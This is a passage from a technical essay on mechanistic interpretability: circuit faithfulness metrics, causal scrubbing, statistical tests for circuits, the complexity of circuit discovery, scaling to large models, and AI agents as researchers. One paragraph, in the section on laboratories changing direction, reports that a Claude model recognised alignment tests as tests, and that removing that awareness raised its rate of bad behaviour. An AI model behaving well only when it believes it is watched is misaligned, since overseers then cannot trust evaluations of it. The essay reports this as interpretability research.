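Later papers use some of these words differently. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues use "completeness" for how much of a behaviour the chosen components account for. They also recommend measuring necessity and sufficiency separately:

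necessity = 1 − (performance without the circuit) / (full performance)

sufficiency = (performance with only the circuit) / (full performance)

A backup path outside a circuit makes the circuit less necessary but no less sufficient. According to the survey, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time.

### Causal scrubbing

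These scores test which components matter, but not what information they carry. *Causal scrubbing*, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests that too. It replaces activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right, and checks whether the behaviour survives. If the hypothesis is that the city affects the answer only through State, the test could go as follows:

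1. Run a prompt about Houston and save the activation that represents State. Houston is also in Texas, so this activation should be interchangeable with the one for Dallas.
2. Run a prompt about Oakland and save everything that the hypothesis treats as irrelevant, such as any direct route from the city to Capital.
3. Put both sets of saved values into a run on the Dallas prompt and check that the answer is still "Austin".

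A network that had memorised the pair Dallas and Austin would fail, because the direct route would now carry information about Oakland. In a longer chain, we repeat the procedure for each variable's causes, working backward to the input.

An interchange intervention usually tests whether the answer changes to a specific new one, while causal scrubbing tests whether the answer stays the same. Scrubbing is therefore good at detecting what a hypothesis leaves out but poor at detecting unnecessary detail. A hypothesis that treated two prompts as equivalent only when they were identical would pass perfectly, because no activation would change, but it would explain nothing.

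### How the test changes the score

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024), the researchers kept the circuit for names fixed and changed how they tested it. They scored it by the percentage of the full model's logit difference that it recovered:

| Choice | Original test | Alternative | Effect of the alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to replace | Whole heads | Single arrows | Much higher |
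| Replacement value | Average over unrelated names | Value from one prompt with unrelated names | Lower |
| Token positions | Specified for each head | Ignored | Lower |
| Prompts in the average | About seven per sentence template | More | Higher |
| Calculation | Average the logit differences, then divide | Divide for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

The last choice can change the faithfulness score substantially. If the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, averaging before dividing gives 2/2.25, or 89%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average to 138%.

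The original score of 87% therefore depends partly on the choice of test. When Miller and colleagues replaced single arrows at the specified positions, the test that best matches the circuit as defined, the median score was well over 100%. Scores also varied widely between prompts, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. An average near 100% can therefore combine prompts on which the circuit scores far above 100% with others on which it fails.

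The right replacement value depends on what we want to explain. Miller and colleagues show this with a tiny transformer that calculates what share of the characters so far are "x". One arrow carries each character's position to an attention head, and this signal is the same for every input of a given length. Replacing it with zeros destroys the calculation, but replacing it with its value from another input changes nothing, so the arrow seems unnecessary. Conmy and colleagues had counted such arrows as part of the correct circuit but searched for them with values from other inputs, which is why ACDC seemed to do badly. Once Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for the search and the reference circuit, all three methods they tested recovered the circuit perfectly. For language models, they suggest zeros if the explanation should include why the model outputs a name at all,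 and averages if it should cover only the choice between names.

Zhang and Nanda (2024) had earlier compared replacing activations with values from other prompts against corrupting the prompt with random noise, and measuring logits against measuring probabilities. According to Miller and colleagues, Zhang and Nanda recommend particular practices and warn that using zeros or noise can push a model far from its normal activations. Miller and colleagues doubt that one method is right for every purpose. Both views seem reasonable. Values from similar prompts are a sensible default for a chain like the Dallas one, which concerns information that varies between prompts, but they will hide any signal the chain needs that stays the same across those prompts.

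Feature circuits have the same problem. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) examines how models process temporarily ambiguous sentences, and reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. Including more features moved the scores towards 1, but not steadily. Barez and colleagues note that such ratios become unstable when the denominator is close to zero, and mention a recent alternative that stays between 0 and 1, which makes scores easier to compare but doesn't settle which replacement to use.

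### Hypothesis tests for circuits

A score of 87% doesn't tell us whether a circuit is good enough. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence:* on a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to do better than the other.
- *Independence:* once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's performance should be statistically independent of the full model's.
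- *Minimality:* removing any arrow from the circuit should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To find out how much an irrelevant arrow matters, the researchers add random paths to the circuit and remove arrows from those.

They applied the tests to six known circuits, two of which were in transformers that somebody had built by hand:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
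|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Names | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Later years ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15") | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |

None of the four circuits from trained models passed all three tests. Shi and colleagues stress that these circuits are still far from random, and that removing 20% of the arrows from two of them had little effect.

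A pass means only that the test found no significant violation, and passing is easier with a small sample. The equivalence test also ignores the size of each difference, so a circuit that did far too well on half of the prompts and far too badly on the other half would pass. It makes sense to report the spread of scores alongside these tests and, as the 2026 results of Makou and colleagues suggest, to keep only the circuit's own arrows when running them.

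### Errors along a chain

All of these tests evaluate a circuit as a whole, but a chain is correct only if every link is correct. If each of five links is correct with probability 0.9, and errors are independent, the chain is correct with probability 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. For the chain to be correct with probability 0.9, each link would need a probability of about 0.98.

Errors probably aren't independent, since one bad transcoder can distort several links. Depending on how the errors are related, the probability for the whole chain could be from 0.5 to 0.9. Nobody has a well-calibrated probability for a typical link, so these numbers only illustrate how quickly confidence should fall as links are added. Ameisen and colleagues saw discrepancies grow from layer to layer, which also suggests that longer chains deserve less confidence.

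A chain can also get a good end-to-end score when its middle step is wrong. Suppose we think a Dallas feature excites a Texas feature, which excites an Austin feature, with coefficients 0.5 and 2. Wright's rule gives a total effect of 1. But suppose the middle feature represents places outside Texas. Dallas suppresses it and it suppresses Austin, so the coefficients are −0.5 and −2, and the total effect is still 1. We can distinguish the two chains by measuring the middle feature when we change Dallas, but not by measuring Austin alone.

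### Testing a chain link by link

The following protocol applies these lessons to the chain City → State → Capital → answer, starting from the Dallas prompt:

1. *Write down the predictions.* For each link, say which variable should change, in which direction and by roughly how much.
2. *Intervene on each link.* Change the city information that reaches State and measure State itself. Then change State and measure Capital, and change Capital and measure the answer.
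3. *Hold the other paths fixed.* Pass each change along one link while everything else keeps its Dallas value. Then block that link and let the change spread by all other routes. Any remaining effect bypasses the link.
4. *Let later components respond.* Repeat the first part of step 3 without holding them fixed. A large difference suggests a backup, erasure or a change in normalisation.
5. *Use values from matched inputs.* Take them from prompts with the same wording but another city. Values from an Oakland prompt should change State and Capital, while values from a Houston prompt shouldn't. Use several cities, and compare the results with changes to random components of the same number.
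6. *Try new inputs.* Use cities, wordings and prompt formats that played no part in finding the chain, and report the results for each prompt as well as the average.

Steps 3 and 5 agree with Rushing and Nanda's advice to avoid zeros, patch paths instead of whole components, or freeze normalisation during an ablation. If a link appears only when we hold the other paths fixed, as we do in any spliced run, we should be less confident that the model normally uses it. A link would be most convincing if its effect were similar whether or not later components can respond.

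Testing a model on new inputs is especially useful when the proposed algorithm would fail on them. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) argues that we learn little about the full model by explaining its behavior on a narrow set of prompt formats. The proposed algorithm for names finds all the names, discards the repeated one and outputs the one that remains. If both names appear twice, no name remains, so a model that still answers correctly must be doing something else, at least on those prompts. Makou and colleagues also cite work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) in which the circuit for names failed systematically on some harmless inputs.

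Small Texan towns that rarely appear in the same text as Austin would be good test cases for the Dallas chain. The model is unlikely to have memorised a direct association between such a town and Austin, so if it still answers "Austin", the route through State should carry more of the effect than it does for Dallas, and the shortcut less.

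## Scaling: many paths, large models, long chains

Testing a proposed chain like City → State → Capital might take only a few hundred runs of the model. But somebody has to propose the chain first, and a network contains far more candidates than anyone could test.

### Counting the paths

In each layer of a transformer, a path can pass through one of the h attention heads or skip them all, which gives h + 1 options. It can then pass through the MLP or skip it. With L layers, the number of paths from input to output is

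(2(h + 1))ᴸ

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it has 26¹² paths, or about 9.5 × 10¹⁶. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take about three million years.

This count leaves out token positions. On the Dallas prompt, a path from "Dallas" to the next token, "is", has to move forward once, through one of 12 heads in one of 12 layers. In each of the other 11 layers, the path has 13 ways to stay at the same token, since it can skip the heads or pass through any head that attends to its own position. The path can also pass through or skip the MLP in each of the 12 layers. This gives 12 × 12 × 13¹¹ × 2¹², or about 10¹⁸ paths between these two tokens alone.

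The same graph has only 11,611 arrows, or 32,491 if we count each head's query, key and value inputs separately, as ACDC does. The number of arrows grows roughly with the square of the number of components, while the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so most search algorithms score arrows rather than paths.

This can lose information because components carry vectors. If each carried a single number and the network were linear, Wright's rule would give the effect of any path from its arrows. For example, suppose one head sends an MLP the information that the state is Texas, and another sends it the information that the question asks for a capital. The MLP passes the first to head A and the second to head B. All four arrows matter, so a good search keeps them, and the resulting graph has four paths through the MLP. Two of these paths carry neither piece of information,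 but we can't tell which two without patching pairs of arrows together.

Searching backward from the answer, as Wang and colleagues did, reduces computation but can miss an effect spread over very many weak paths. A path chosen at random in GPT-2 Small passes through about 17 components, far more than the number of steps in a chain like the Dallas one. Elhage and colleagues found that paths through composed heads contributed little in their small model, at least with frozen attention patterns. If large models are similar, nearly all their paths have negligible effects individually, but the combined effect may still be significant.

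### Why finding a circuit is hard

Checking whether a given circuit produces the right answer on a prompt takes one run. Finding the smallest circuit that does so is much harder, because a network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible subsets. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied many such problems in MLPs. They proved that finding a sufficient circuit below a given size is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the network's size unless P = NP. Many of the problems remain hard even when the network or the circuit has to be small in some respect, or when an approximate answer is enough. Requiring the circuit to work on every possible input makes the problem harder, because even checking one candidate can then involve exponentially many inputs.

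Some more modest problems are tractable, such as finding neurons that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another, or finding a *quasi-minimal* circuit, which works but contains at least one neuron whose removal would break it. If neurons are removed one at a time in any fixed order, some removal must break the circuit, because the full network works and the empty one doesn't. The circuit just before that removal is quasi-minimal, and binary search can find it among 10,000 neurons in about 14 tests. But this guarantees only that one neuron matters, and thousands of others in the circuit could be irrelevant.

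ACDC deletes arrows one at a time, which is also fast but doesn't always find the smallest circuit. In the earlier example with contributions of +0.8 and −0.8, removing either path alone changes the output, so ACDC would keep both, even though removing both would leave the output unchanged. Keeping both arguably explains the network better, and if so, it matters less that the smallest circuit is hard to find.

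These are also worst-case results, and trained networks may have structure that makes typical cases easier. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which cites this work, aims to automate circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

### Exact causes in small models

An exact search is possible when the causal model is small. *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* uses Halpern and Pearl's definition, in which a set of variables is an *actual cause* of an outcome if changing those variables would change the outcome, possibly with some other variables held at their actual values, and no smaller subset meets this condition.

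In the paper's example, a loan applicant has a high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. The network gives the applicant a risk score of 0.66, and the bank treats scores of 0.5 or higher as high risk. With low expenses the score would be 0.41, so high expenses are a cause of the high-risk rating. Removing the negative cashflow isn't enough by itself to change the rating, because according to the causal model the applicant would then have unsecured exposure. It is enough if we hold unsecured exposure at its actual value, so negative cashflow is also a cause.

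Each variable can belong to the cause, stay at its actual value or follow its equation, so n variables allow about 3ⁿ combinations. The algorithm checks these in groups. For each group, it computes the lowest and highest value each variable could take, then passes these ranges through the network. If every output in the resulting range leads to the same outcome, the algorithm is finished with that group. Otherwise it splits the group and tries again.

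With a limit of three minutes per case, the algorithm found every minimal cause in all the test models with up to 28 variables, the largest of which allow about 2.3 × 10¹³ combinations. A third of the runs timed out at 30 variables, and all did at 34. Brute force failed from 22 variables onward. Network size mattered much less than the number of variables, and with ten variables, going from 96 to 8,160 hidden units had little effect on the running time. More than two thirds of the completed runs found several minimal causes, so even an exact method often doesn't give a single explanation.

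The variables here are yes-or-no properties of the input, and their equations are known. Applying the method inside a language model would first require a few dozen internal variables and the equations connecting them, which are most of what researchers are trying to discover. An attribution graph with 200 nodes would allow more than 10⁹⁵ combinations.

### Larger models and longer outputs

*Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) was an early test of circuit methods on a large model. The researchers studied how DeepMind's Chinchilla picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and, with 80 layers of 64 heads, about 10¹⁶⁹ paths. Patching and similar methods still worked at this scale, and identified a small set of heads and MLPs that directly affect the letter. Interpreting the heads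 was harder. Some seemed to use a feature like "the nth item in a list", but this only partly explained the heads' behavior when the researchers replaced the usual letters with random ones.

Attribution graphs have more readable variables, but Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from them on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Each graph explains just one output token. If a model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers, a complete account at this level of detail would need 10,000 graphs, connected by tokens sampled partly at random.

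The transcoders behind these graphs also take a lot of compute to train. In a cross-layer transcoder, each layer's features need a separate set of output weights for that layer and every later one. An 18-layer model needs 171 sets, compared with 18 if each layer has its own transcoder. Even a single-layer transcoder can require a lot of training. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained one on 1.6 billion activations from a transformer that was itself trained on only 98 million tokens. That ratio may not hold for large models, which are trained on far more text, but a new model will usually need a new transcoder.

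Once someone has done the training, others can use the results, as they do on Neuronpedia. In May 2026, Luger and colleagues released the code for HeadVis, their tool for examining attention heads, with a demonstration on Gemma 3.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe the *J++ lens*, which reads concepts from a model's intermediate layers. It builds on the earlier J-lens, which averages measurements of how small changes to a layer's activations affect what comes later. Some token positions give very noisy measurements, so the new version sorts the activations into clusters and largely ignores those that give poor readings. In their tests, it revealed the intermediate variables in a model's reasoning more reliably than two earlier lenses. They have released the code, the lenses and an online demonstration. A tool like this might indicate that Texas is present at some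 layer of the Dallas prompt, which is an easy way to get a hypothesis to test by intervention.

### From one prompt to all prompts

A graph for the Dallas prompt doesn't show what the same components do on other prompts. Luger and colleagues list several heads that turned out to have wider roles than researchers first thought. For example, one head that continues sequences also copies text, makes comparisons and helps produce acronyms. A single graph that applies to every prompt would be better, and the weights seem a natural place to look for it because they don't change between prompts.

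We can calculate a *virtual weight* between any two features by multiplying what the first adds to the residual stream by what the second reads from it. But the stream is narrow. Elhage and colleagues point out that each half of a 50-layer transformer has about 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. That many directions can't all be perpendicular, so a Texas feature may have a sizeable virtual weight to a Swedish grammar feature just because their directions happen to overlap. Connections like this, which are useless or harmful to the model's predictions, are called *interference weights*.

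Turner and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. They replaced its MLP with a transcoder of 4,096 features, plus an error term that kept the output exact. They then computed all of the virtual weights, about 331 million, between tokens, positions, features and logits.

For each virtual weight, they defined two quantities. *Effectiveness* is how much the weight changes the model's predictions, and *helpfulness* is how much worse the predictions become without it. For example, given "ACETYLCHOLIN", the model correctly predicts "E", but the largest virtual weight from the last token, "IN", to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Other paths outweigh its contribution, so this weight is only about a thousandth as effective as the best weights from the same token.

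Large weights are sometimes a good guide to what a feature does. The largest ones from a feature for Chinese text favour pieces of Chinese characters. But another feature, which responds to line breaks in computer code, has its largest positive weights from token positions. Position also affects this feature through attention, and the two contributions almost cancel. Reading only the direct weights would therefore wrongly suggest that the feature tracks position in the text. This is a real example of the cancelling paths that make causal discovery difficult.

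Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the model's loss by only about 0.01, from around 3.3, and removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1. Keeping just 1% damaged the model badly. In a random sample, 47.6% of the weights were helpful on average, though many of these effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Turner and colleagues conclude that tens of millions of weights in this one-layer model would still need interpreting.

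Turner and colleagues get a smaller number with a less demanding standard. They estimate that 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, provide 90% of the total helpfulness. That is still more than twice the original model's parameter count, and removing all the other weights together could have effects that the estimate ignores. The researchers think the main problem is the choice of variables. The model might need far fewer connections if we described it in terms of, say, parts of speech and languages instead of individual tokens.

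Interference weights were the original reason for making a separate graph for each prompt. If the Texas feature and the Swedish feature are never active on the same prompt, no graph has an arrow between them. But each graph covers only one prompt, so finding a pattern common to many prompts requires comparing their graphs.

### The laboratories change direction

Scaling difficulties like these have led two large research groups to change their priorities. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) explains that Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now picks problems that matter for safety, tries the simplest methods first, and measures progress on concrete tasks.

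Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in all of a set of alignment tests, but it often recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic researchers found a direction for this awareness by comparing one pair of prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of bad behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. They still understood the model very incompletely, and nobody had traced a chain from noticing the test to behaving well.

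Nanda and colleagues think complete reverse-engineering is still far off because of superposition, the errors that sparse autoencoders and similar methods leave, self-repair, and the growing complexity of models that sample long outputs and use tools. They don't think others should abandon this ambitious approach, but they want it judged by its results on real tasks.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on December 3, 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading their text is becoming a less reliable way to catch problems. Another is that Anthropic increasingly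 has to investigate why its models have misbehaved.

These decisions are evidence that complete causal accounts take a lot of work to produce, but not that short chains are impossible to recover. Investigating incidents is a reason to recover some chains, since it helps to know which internal step led to an action. Nanda and colleagues also accept that a correct prediction about an intervention can be a good test of understanding, and the link-by-link tests of the Dallas chain are predictions of that kind.

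Researchers at Goodfire are much more optimistic. Cammarata argues that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. He also retrained improved versions of InceptionV1, an older image model, over a 300-fold range of sizes and found them broadly readable at every size. A small version may have one neuron that responds to all cars, while a larger one has separate neurons for particular kinds of car. On this view, a larger model has more variables to read, but each one is no harder to understand.

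If Cammarata is right, some of the obstacles that Nanda and colleagues list would disappear, because researchers could use the network's own neurons without undoing superposition, training a transcoder or accepting its errors. Shone and Dunlap's finding that what a neuron adds to the residual stream keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers is also somewhat encouraging. But self-repair and long outputs would be as difficult as before, and having readable neurons wouldn't reduce the number of arrows between them.

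*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to Goodfire by the LessWrong user testingthewaters (2026), raises the question of which prompts the evidence covers. This research was originally meant partly to anticipate unexpected behaviour, including in situations unlike the training data. A neuron's description may be accurate on ordinary text without telling us what the neuron does in those situations.

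### Automated researchers

In 2025, Anthropic reported that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. AI agents can now do much of this work. Tigges and colleagues used agents to describe neurons and run experiments on them. From these descriptions, a model could write text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This is a stronger test than matching a label to existing examples, because the description has to work on new text.

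Recent models can read weights directly. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a network that plays a video game, and it identified the game as Breakout without using any tools. They also asked it to make Qwen3.5-0.8B better at mathematics without training it. Astra found a problem in the weights that made the model repeat itself endlessly, and fixed it by editing roughly 130,000 of them (0.016%). The model's score on a mathematics test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%, and its score on an instruction-following test tripled.

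This is impressive evidence that an AI model can find weights that matter, and the improvement on a second kind of task makes it less likely that the repair fit the mathematics test by luck. But the repair doesn't establish the whole mechanism, since many other edits might also have stopped the repetition. Recognising Breakout is also easier than explaining how the network chooses each move.

Agents mostly reduce human labour. They can label thousands of nodes, propose chains and run the tedious controls that people often skip. They can't test 10¹⁷ paths one by one, and the NP-hardness results apply to them too. But they may guess well enough that they need to test only a few of the possible chains.

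Searches that make it easy to test many chains also produce more false discoveries. If agents propose 1,000 wrong chains and each has a 5% chance of passing a test, about 50 will pass. Reporting only those 50 would make the search look very successful. A better procedure would hide a set of prompts and interventions from the searching agents, record how many chains they tried, and have a separate agent use the hidden set to retest the chains that passed.
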